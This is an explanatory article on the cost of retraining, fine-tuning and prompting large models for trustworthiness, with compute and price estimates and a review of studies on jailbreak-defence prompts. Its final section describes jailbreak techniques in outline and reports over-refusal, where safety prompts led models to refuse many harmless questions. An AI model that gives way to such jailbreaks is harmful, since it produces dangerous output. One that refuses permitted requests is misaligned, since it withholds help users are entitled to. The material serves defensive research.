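# Retraining, fine-tuning or prompting: the cost and practicality of making large models trustworthy

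## What do retraining, fine-tuning and prompting each change in a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who wants to make a model safer, fairer or more private can change either. Retraining repeats the long first stage of training with different data or a different method. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a smaller dataset. Prompting changes the input but not the weights.

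Retraining, fine-tuning and prompting differ greatly in cost, and researchers designed most of the established methods for trustworthy machine learning around retraining, the most expensive of the three. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) surveyed those methods and proposed the cheaper routes as a substitute when the model is large. Judging that proposal requires knowing how developers build a model, who has access to it at each stage, and how the methods change the training objective.

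### The life of a large model

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the weights that the previous stage produced. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents the whole sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models that it released with their data and code. The largest has about 375 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model starts from initial values that hold no knowledge and learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continues this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen long documents, worked reasoning, and instructions with their answers. In post-training, the team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in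 which a program scores the outcome of each attempt and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations of good answers. The team optimised the model for fast use and checked it for safety only after all these stages.

When a safety check on a finished model finds a fault, the developer can change the last stage of training or go back to an earlier one, and the choice affects the cost. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the finished model as a nested expression, in which pretraining is applied to random weights, midtraining to the result, and post-training to the result of that. Changing one stage alters the input to every later stage, so a developer who redoes pretraining must also redo midtraining and post-training,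 while one who changes only post-training can keep the results of the earlier stages.

Retraining can also start with weights from an earlier model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers copied over the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and then trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, which is still a full-sized training run.

Papers use the names of training stages inconsistently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase that comes between the other two and is between them in length. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) counts its midtraining, roughly 60 billion tokens, as part of post-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in filtering pretraining data, has a similar stage of about 50 billion tokens called annealing.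 In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, which is under 2% as much, while the K2 Team's figure is nearer 13%. A safety gain attributed to midtraining may therefore have taken 50 billion tokens or almost forty times that.

Once a model is deployed, the company that runs it usually places standing instructions ahead of each user's text, and it may filter the model's inputs and outputs. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, the damage is smaller.

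### Who can act at which stage

The developer can intervene at any stage. A company that has downloaded open weights can fine-tune and prompt the model as it likes, but it usually lacks the training data. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight releases, which contain the final model, from fully open ones such as their own, which add the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Without the data, a company cannot remove a set of documents and repeat the pretraining, whatever its budget. It also cannot mix the original data into its own fine-tuning, a common precaution against the loss of old abilities. Amazon emphasizes this risk and sells a remedy for it, so its claims call for some caution, but Liu and colleagues cite independent research on the same problem, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

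Customers who can only send text to a model and receive text back, through an API, have the fewest ways to change it, and OpenAI is withdrawing one of them. For years, customers could upload examples and have OpenAI fine-tune a model on them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the self-serve fine-tuning platform lost access to it on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. After that, self-serve customers will be left with the prompt and whatever checks they build around the model.

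By contrast, *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lets paying customers start from checkpoints taken during pretraining, midtraining or post-training, and blend their own data with Amazon's. What an API customer can change in a model therefore depends on what the seller offers.

### What counts as trustworthy

Trustworthiness covers properties that have little in common except that average accuracy does not guarantee them. The first five definitions below follow the TrustLLM benchmark, as summarised in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026). Calibration is a standard addition to these.

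| Property | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The model produces no harmful or unlawful output | It gives a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent |
| Robustness | Performance holds steady when inputs vary | One misspelt word flips its verdict on a film review |
| Fairness | Demographic groups meet no bias or discrimination | It ranks the same CV lower under a woman's name |
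| Privacy | Personal and sensitive data stay protected | It recites a private person's phone number from its training data |
| Truthfulness | What the model asserts is accurate | It cites a court case that never took place |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right | It claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time |

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in the safety row, so careful evaluations also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

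Researchers score the properties with fixed test sets. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) lists TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions tend to draw fluent but false answers; BBQ, which tests for social bias; and HarmBench, a standard suite of attacks. The categories overlap. That paper classes HarmBench under adversarial robustness, but the attacks aim to produce harmful output, so a model that resists them also scores as safer. Surveys also differ in which properties they include. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) adds machine ethics. Liu and colleagues concentrate on robustness, fairness and interpretability (whether people can tell which features a model relied on) and exclude privacy, so their proposal applies to privacy only by analogy.

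They also insist that these words mean nothing until someone specifies them. A model is robust against something in particular. It can be unfair in two ways, which need different repairs. It may use an attribute it should ignore, such as ethnicity when predicting salary, or it may work worse for people who were scarce in the data, as when a face recogniser trained on white faces fails on Asian ones.

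### Training as minimising an average

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average error on the training data as small as possible. Liu and colleagues write it, in the usual notation, as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *f*(*x*; θ) for the model's output on input *x*, and *y* for the right answer. The loss ℓ grows as the output gets further from *y*. In pretraining, *x* is a stretch of text and *y* is the next token.

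The formula doesn't take into account how the model arrives at its answers. The survey's running example is a classifier that must tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water behind them, so a model can do well by looking only at the background. In an invented set of 1,000 photographs, 950 have the expected background, so a rule that uses only the background gets 50 wrong, or 5%. A rule that uses the shell gets 80 wrong, because shells are sometimes half hidden. The background rule therefore has the lower average error, but it can fail on a sea turtle photographed in a crate.

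One family of methods replaces each training input with the worst altered version of it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x':\,d(x',x_i)\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x';\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches all inputs *x′* within a distance ε of the original for the one that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to do better on that input. If "within ε" includes the same animal against any other background, the background rule now errs on all 1,000 photographs, while the shell rule still errs on 80. When the alterations are tiny changes to pixels, researchers call the method adversarial training. The standard search holds the weights fixed and changes the input step by step to increase the loss. Because the search restarts at every weight update, each update needs several more passes through the model. This is manageable for a small image classifier,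 but it multiplies the already enormous cost of training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The other common change keeps the average and adds a charge for something unwanted:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,R(x_i;\theta)\Big]$$

*R* measures the unwanted behavior, and λ sets how much *R* counts relative to accuracy. In some methods, *R* is the difference between the model's outputs for an input and for an altered copy of it. In others, a second, smaller model is trained to predict the background, or a person's sex or ethnicity, from the main model's internal representation of the input. *R* rises as those predictions improve, so training pushes the main model to discard that information.

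A simpler method, which can be combined with either, is to give some examples more weight. If each of the 50 odd photographs counts double, the background rule's weighted error rises to 9.5%. The shell rule's error stays at 8%, provided its mistakes are spread evenly across the photographs, and is now the lower of the two.

All of these need knowledge from outside the data. Someone has to specify which alterations should make no difference, which attribute the model should ignore, or which examples are too rare. That is easy for photographs of turtles, but it is much less clear what "within ε" should mean for open-ended text.

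Reinforcement learning fits the scheme only loosely, because it maximises a reward rather than comparing answers with a fixed right one. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, learns the reward from people's rankings of answers. It too uses a penalty, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting version. According to the evidence Liu and colleagues had in 2023, this method improved truthfulness and reduced toxic output but did not reduce bias between social groups.

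### The same objective with less freedom

Liu and colleagues then observe that the cheaper routes minimise the same average loss and differ in what they allow to move.

Full fine-tuning uses the first formula unchanged. Every weight can change, but training starts from the pretrained values, and small steps over a short run keep the weights close to them.

Parameter-efficient tuning (PEFT) freezes the pretrained weights, written Θ, and trains a small added set θ:

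$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f(x;\Theta,\theta),\,y\big),\qquad |\theta|\ll|\Theta|$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over the data. LoRA, the best-known method of this kind, adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix.

With prompting, the model stays entirely as it was and a function *h* rewrites the input:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f(h(x;\theta);\Theta),\,y\big)$$

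The survey uses this last formula for both prompt-tuning and prompts written in plain words, which are better kept apart. In prompt-tuning, θ is a set of numerical vectors placed before the text. Finding them requires training and access to the model's internals, so prompt-tuning belongs with PEFT. Writing a prompt in plain words requires neither, and the writer rarely minimises anything in the mathematical sense. They try a few wordings, perhaps add some worked examples, and keep what works.

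The worst-case step, the penalty and the weighting can in principle be added to any of the three methods, because all three share the same objective. The survey collects cases where researchers had already done this. Some swapped gendered words in sentences and trained a language model to represent both versions alike. Others sorted search queries into clusters and trained a retrieval model taking into account the clusters it served worst.

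Even if the problem can be written down, it may have no good solution, because there may be no small θ that gives a low worst-case loss. LoRA can reach only some of the weight settings that full fine-tuning can, so its best possible score on the training objective can match full fine-tuning's but never beat it. However, a model that cannot move far from its pretrained weights is less likely to forget what it learned in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues cite several findings that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model less robust.

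Prompting leaves the weights Θ unchanged, so it also can't remove anything stored in them. A prompt can instruct a model never to reveal a phone number it has memorised, but the number is still in the weights. That may be good enough behind an API, where the provider controls the standing instructions, but once the weights are public, anyone running the model can delete the prompt.

### The claim from 2023

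In Section 4 of the survey, Liu and colleagues write that retraining large models with the established methods might relieve some of the models' problems but is "often impractical due to the substantial parameter and data sizes". The alternatives are fine-tuning, parameter-efficient tuning and prompting, which researchers developed for performance and efficiency but which "also provide opportunities to enhance the models' trustworthiness".

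The passage is hard to fault as an account of what most organisations could afford in 2023, but it asserts this without giving cost figures. The word "opportunities" also indicates little about how large a gain would be or how long it would last. The survey itself reports that direct fine-tuning on a specialist field can seem to fix a weakness until more demanding tests expose others.

The claim also implies that retraining is a separate expense, as it would be for a hospital with a downloaded model. A developer that is about to pretrain its next model anyway pays only what the trustworthiness method adds to a run already in the budget. Midtraining, which the survey does not list among its routes, is another option for that developer, at a fraction of the length of pretraining. So the claim needs to be tested for one property and one kind of organization at a time.

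## What does it cost to retrain a large model?

Liu and colleagues judged retraining impractical but did not say how much it costs. The cost depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on.

### Counting the operations

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model is

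$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 has three equal parts. In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out who is to blame for the error, so to speak, and it costs twice as much. It spends 2 FLOP per parameter carrying the error back from each layer to the one before, and another 2 computing the gradient, the direction in which each weight should change. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and *P* then counts only the parameters that a token actually uses.

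For example, *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment in keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The developers used Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip (GPU) with a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second is a realistic rate for a well-run job. At that rate, the run would take about 15,800 GPU-hours. The developers report 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 chips.

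Their chips did about 8.3 FLOP per parameter and token, more than the formula predicts. To save memory, the developers discarded many intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputed them during the backward pass. The chips ran at 56% of their peak, but more than a quarter of that work was overhead of this kind, which brings the useful rate back to 4 × 10¹⁴.

Suppose a company fine-tunes the same model on 64 million tokens, say 64,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1.8 GPU-hours. Pretraining takes about 8,600 times as much compute because it uses proportionally more text.

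### From GPU-hours to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars with

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second}\times\text{utilisation}\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of the hardware's peak computing speed that the job achieves, about 40% in the example. A range of 15% to 35% has been assumed for pretraining on a close relative of the H100. At those rates, the 6.9-billion-parameter run would need between 18,000 and 43,000 GPU-hours, so an inexperienced team could pay almost three times as much as in the example for the same model.

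The hourly price of a GPU varies about as widely. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For rentals without a long commitment, Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range of $2 to $12 and cites a market median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which rents out GPUs itself. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid blocks from Amazon's cloud at $5.97.

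| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model | H100-hours | At $2.35 | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, 550 billion tokens | 15,800 | $37,000 | $54,000 | $94,000 |
| Midtraining alone, 50 billion tokens | 1,440 | $3,400 | $4,900 | $8,600 |
| Full fine-tuning, 64 million tokens | 1.8 | $4 | $6 | $11 |

Many organisations could afford the $54,000 needed to retrain a model of this size. But 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the developers did not try to match the best models of that size. They stopped training when the model reached 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25%, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments.

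### What LoRA saves

LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed, so training needs no gradients for them, which removes one of the three 2-FLOP steps. Training still requires the forward pass and propagating the error back through the layers to the small added matrices. Compute therefore falls from 6 to about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the 64-million-token job takes 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 1.8. At $3.39 per GPU-hour, that saves about two dollars.

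LoRA saves far more memory. Most developers fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and many also keep a second, more precise copy of the weights. With 16-bit weights and gradients, the memory use in bytes is as follows.

| Held in memory for each pretrained parameter | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The weight itself | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
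| Its gradient | 2 bytes | none |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 bytes | none |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 bytes | none |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 6.9 billion parameters | 110 GB | 14 GB |

Each number in the added matrices needs the full 16 bytes, but there are few of these numbers. A square weight matrix in this model has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million numbers. Two LoRA matrices with an inner width of 16 hold 131,000 numbers in total, under 1% as many. If the added matrices hold 1% as many numbers as the whole model, they take up 1.1 GB.

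An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so full fine-tuning of this small model needs at least two. LoRA fits on one, with ample room for the intermediate results that both methods must also store. For a model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the K2 Team's largest, full fine-tuning needs 6,000 GB, or 75 H100s, before storing any intermediate results. LoRA needs about ten. A hospital or small company may therefore choose between the two methods based on how many GPUs it can get at one time, even when the GPU-hours would cost very little either way.

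### The frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 22,000 times the compute in the worked example. At the same useful rate and the contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, that run would take about 350 million GPU-hours and cost about $800 million.

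Large developers usually pay less than this, because they own their chips or negotiate private terms. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of past runs from cloud rental rates and from depreciation and energy, and found that the rental estimates were about twice as high. Halving the $800 million gives roughly $400 million. This is consistent with a chart of Epoch AI's estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 dollars, $400 million is about ten times the cost of training GPT-4.

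Estimates for particular closed models are much less certain. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on a remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The plausible range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

Almost no information was available about the compute used to train the closed models of 2026 until December. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them far less, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). His statement gives an upper limit for most of the models but no figure for any one of them. McCandlish later confirmed that the total includes post-training,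 according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models fall below 10²⁶, so even a careful outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million at the contract price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which includes serving customers as well as training. One such run would be less than 2% of that, so the rental value of the chips can't be the only reason for a company of this size to avoid retraining.

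### Costs outside the final run

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training runs for their released models with their total spending on research and development compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, of which 9.6% went on final runs. The proportions were similarly low at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public: 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

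These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and falls to about 12% without its video models. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than an optimized final run does, so they probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, which is what these percentages measure.

A developer that retrains for safety would not have to pay for all of that exploration again. It can reuse its existing recipe if it changes only the data, but a new training method requires new small-scale trials because a mistake in the full run is so expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says such experiments are essential before committing to a long pretraining run.

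*Deep Ignorance* illustrates the gap at a smaller scale. Its compute contract for pretraining was $476,000, about nine times the price of one run at $3.39 per GPU-hour. Part of the difference is that the team trained several versions. The released models account for four long pretraining runs and eight short final stages, or about 68,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the contract by those hours gives an average of about $7 per GPU-hour, so the team either paid well above today's median price or did a lot of training that did not produce a released model.

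The cost of retraining also includes staff and sometimes data. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* includes researchers' pay and experiments in its most complete estimates, which cover GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A developer who removes documents from the training data must replace them, reuse what is left or accept a shorter run. The *Deep Ignorance* team reused some of its text, but a company that wants new text may have to buy a licence.

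After pretraining, the developer must redo midtraining and post-training. It must also repeat the safety tests, because results for the old model do not carry over to a new one. On 100,000 H100s at the useful rate above, a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost five months, before any post-training. Epoch AI concluded that market pressure probably led OpenAI to decide against a longer effort on GPT-5, which used less compute than GPT-4.5. Similar pressure would make a company unlikely to wait for a safer version of a model it already has.

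Developers who can afford the chips may also be unable to get them. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand rental GPUs of every type had sold out, and that customers who had them were refusing to give them back.

### Reinforcement learning makes post-training expensive

People usually have to write or check every example used in supervised fine-tuning, so the datasets are small and training on them is cheap. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit on data, because the model generates its own training text by attempting each problem many times.

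Training the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems, with 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would mean generating and learning from 6.4 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as in the fine-tuning example. These settings are invented but ordinary. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, so the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The chips also run less efficiently, because a model generates text one token at a time, and at each step the chip must read the weights from memory to do relatively little arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they assume 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 10%, the example takes about 990 GPU-hours and costs $3,400, more than 500 times as much as fine-tuning on 64 million tokens. That is only 6% of the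 cost of the whole pretraining run, but ten times as many problems would bring it to more than half.

Developers have good reason to spend the money. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. IT之家's news report on the article, *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Proposal*, lists those losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

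So most of the improvement between those models came after pretraining. The figures don't show how much compute that took, because either a better reinforcement-learning method or a longer run could raise a score. McCandlish's ceiling does give an upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, whose pretraining and reinforcement learning together used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Pretraining still matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published losses as almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer retraining a current model from the start has to pay for two expensive stages.

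So post-training may no longer be cheap. A short supervised stage at the end, or a LoRA adapter, costs about as much as it did before. But a developer that wants to change the rewards in the main reinforcement-learning stage has to rerun that stage, which may be a large project.

### Full cost and marginal cost

The full cost of retraining can differ greatly from the marginal cost of adding a trustworthiness method to a run that is already planned. The full cost is everything a developer spends on a run it would not otherwise have made, including the later stages it must repeat. The marginal cost is the difference in cost between the planned run with the method and the same run without it.

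The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* uses a list of keywords to pick out suspicious documents, and a small language model then decides which of those to remove. *Deep Ignorance* calculates that the most compute-intensive version of the filter added 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute for training. About 70% of that went on preparing the filter, mostly on having a larger model produce and label examples, which would not need to be repeated to filter more text.

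The filter cost more than the FLOP figure suggests. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the time for a training run. At $3.39 an hour, that is nearly $10,000, compared with $54,000 for a new run. The cost was probably higher because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, which left many of the GPUs idle. Running the search on cheaper machines could probably bring the cost much closer to 1% of that of a training run.

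The filter also uses less compute relative to training as models grow. Its compute depends on how much text it processes, so a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, needs ten times the training compute but no more filtering.

This saving doesn't apply to other methods. In the worst-case training described earlier, each step of the search for a harmful input takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, because it needs a forward pass and a backward pass but no gradients for the weights. Three steps add 12 FLOP to the usual 6, which triples the run's compute. At the scale of Grok 4, this method would add twice the cost of the original run.

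To pay only the marginal price, a developer has to choose the method before the relevant stage of a planned run begins. If the developer finds a fault after pretraining, it can sometimes return to a saved checkpoint and repeat midtraining, which uses 9% of the compute in the worked example. It can also wait and add the method to its next model, but people will keep using the faulty one in the meantime.

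## How far can prompting alone make a model more trustworthy?

A developer that finds a fault in a finished model can change the prompt without a training run, and the change takes effect with the next query. Most research on safety prompts is about jailbreaks, which are messages meant to get a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. A typical jailbreak asks the model to play a character with no rules, then puts the harmful request inside the story.

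### Four kinds of safety prompt

The simplest kind of prompting is a system prompt, a company's standing instructions to its model. Meta's Llama 2 report includes one that asks for safe and accurate answers, and later researchers often use that prompt as a baseline.

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) put two sentences before the user's message and one after it to remind ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. They combined 58 jailbreaks with ten harmful instructions, and the reminder reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 67% to 19%. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little effort into teaching it values, the share fell only from 87% to 70%. Xie and colleagues infer that a reminder works only if earlier training has taught the model what to refuse.

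Worked examples in a prompt show the model how to respond. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes a defence that places several harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's message. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined examples with an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. Their prompt, usually called "Goal", has one harmless question with a helpful answer and one harmful question with a refusal. Each example also includes a short written check of whether an answer would break the instruction.

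The Goal prompt cut the success rate of jailbreaks against ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%, while a reminder cut it to 28.1%. Attacks that took the prompt into account succeeded 7.8% of the time. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, the Goal prompt cut the rate from 64.5% to 20.8% and the reminder cut it to 51.6%, so the examples in the Goal prompt seem to make up for some of the missing training.

Intention analysis adds a turn to the conversation. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) first asked the model to state the essential intention of the user's message, then asked for an answer that followed its safety policy. This cut the average success rate of five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna from 79% to about 3%.

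Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* that such gains come from getting a model to use a judgement it can already make. When asked to judge 500 harmful requests disguised by a method called ReNeLLM, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% as harmful, but it resisted only 8% when it simply responded to them. The disguise moved the model's internal representation of a request towards those of harmless requests, and an instruction to judge the request moved it back. Their own prompt, SAGE, asks for a safety judgement and an answer in a single turn. If their explanation is right, it would also account for why a short reminder did so little for Vicuna.

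### The side effects of a safety prompt

Papers that introduce a safety prompt usually test little besides safety. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no training, 22 of which aimed to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks. Few of the 27 looked at truthfulness or bias, and the early ones rarely measured over-refusal. About half had no results for models of 12 billion parameters or more.

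Si and colleagues then ran the same tests on four open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They compared the Llama 2 system prompt, the Goal prompt, intention analysis and SAGE with four methods that need access to the model's internals. Two of those four steer the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers, and the other two change decoding, the step that picks each next token.

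The table shows how the system prompt affects Mistral-7B and the largest model. HarmBench here consists of 200 harmful requests. XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so any refusal is an over-refusal. MMLU is a four-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

| Test | Mistral-7B, no prompt | Mistral-7B, system prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, no prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, system prompt |
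|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | 67.5% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 48.7% | 50.4% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Accuracy on the bias test (BBQ) | 86.7% | 76.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 9% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.6% | 52.1% | 63.8% | 55.7% |

The prompt made Mistral-7B refuse 45 more of the 200 harmful requests, but its bias-test accuracy fell by ten points and its over-refusal more than doubled. The 70B model gained less because it had less room to improve, and its bias-test accuracy and over-refusal worsened much less. But its MMLU score fell further than Mistral's.

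A system prompt does more harm than good when a model is already cautious. Llama-2-7B refused 98.5% of harmful requests without a prompt. Adding the system prompt raised that to 100%, a difference of three requests, but also raised refusals of harmless questions from 40% to 91%. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also reports that prompts emphasising safety worsen over-refusal.

Si and colleagues suggest that newer and larger models are better at following a safety prompt without becoming too cautious elsewhere. The system prompt results support this, but the Goal prompt results do not, since the 70B model refused every harmful request but its accuracy on the bias test fell from 94.8% to 65.5%. The effect on truthfulness also depended on the prompt. Intention analysis raised Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score from 30.7% to 40.9%, whereas SAGE lowered the scores of all four models.

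The comparison methods also had problems. One decoding method, DoLA, changed most scores only slightly. The other, ROSE, raised truthfulness on every model but reduced accuracy on the bias test. With one activation-steering method, using settings meant to improve truthfulness, the 70B model refused no harmful requests and its answers got the lowest possible score for quality.

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of one prompt, one steering method and one decoding method. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. They rate a combination that uses the system prompt as the best overall. It raised refusals of harmful requests to 100% and the TruthfulQA score from 31.5% to 33.7%, but lowered accuracy on the bias test from 46.1% to 42.9%. It also made the model refuse 83% of harmless questions, which few companies would accept in a product.

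The combinations were tested only on Llama-2-7B, which already answered just three of the 200 harmful requests, so its safety could hardly improve. The three combinations that raised accuracy on the bias test raised it by at most 1.4 points, and all of them made the model less safe and its answers much worse. These results are a reason not to expect much from combining these methods, but a model with more room to improve might behave differently.

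### What the scores measure

Si and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "I cannot" and "I'm unable", but also "I must", "As an", "illegal" and "harmful". A reply counts as a refusal even if it gives full instructions for a burglary and adds that burglary is illegal. A reply also counts as a refusal if it notes that a question about killing a computer process is not harmful and then answers it.

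SAGE prompts the model to assess harm, which makes the words counted as signs of refusal more likely to appear in its answers. By this count, Mistral-7B with SAGE refused 100% of harmless XSTest questions, but some of those "refusals" were probably answers that contained a listed word. Another model gave Mistral's answers to ordinary requests 9.1 out of 10 with SAGE and 8.2 without it. XSTest questions are more likely to provoke a refusal than ordinary requests are, but a model that had become so unwilling to answer would be unlikely to improve on ordinary requests.

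Phrase matching can also miss refusals. Ding and colleagues used it alongside GPT-4o, which rated each reply from 1 (completely harmless) to 5. With intention analysis, Qwen2.5-7B's replies to plain harmful requests averaged 1, but phrase matching counted 12% of them as successful attacks, presumably because the model had declined in words that were not on the list. The large jump in Mistral's refusals with the system prompt is probably real, because both versions of the model were scored against the same list, but differences of a few points may not be.

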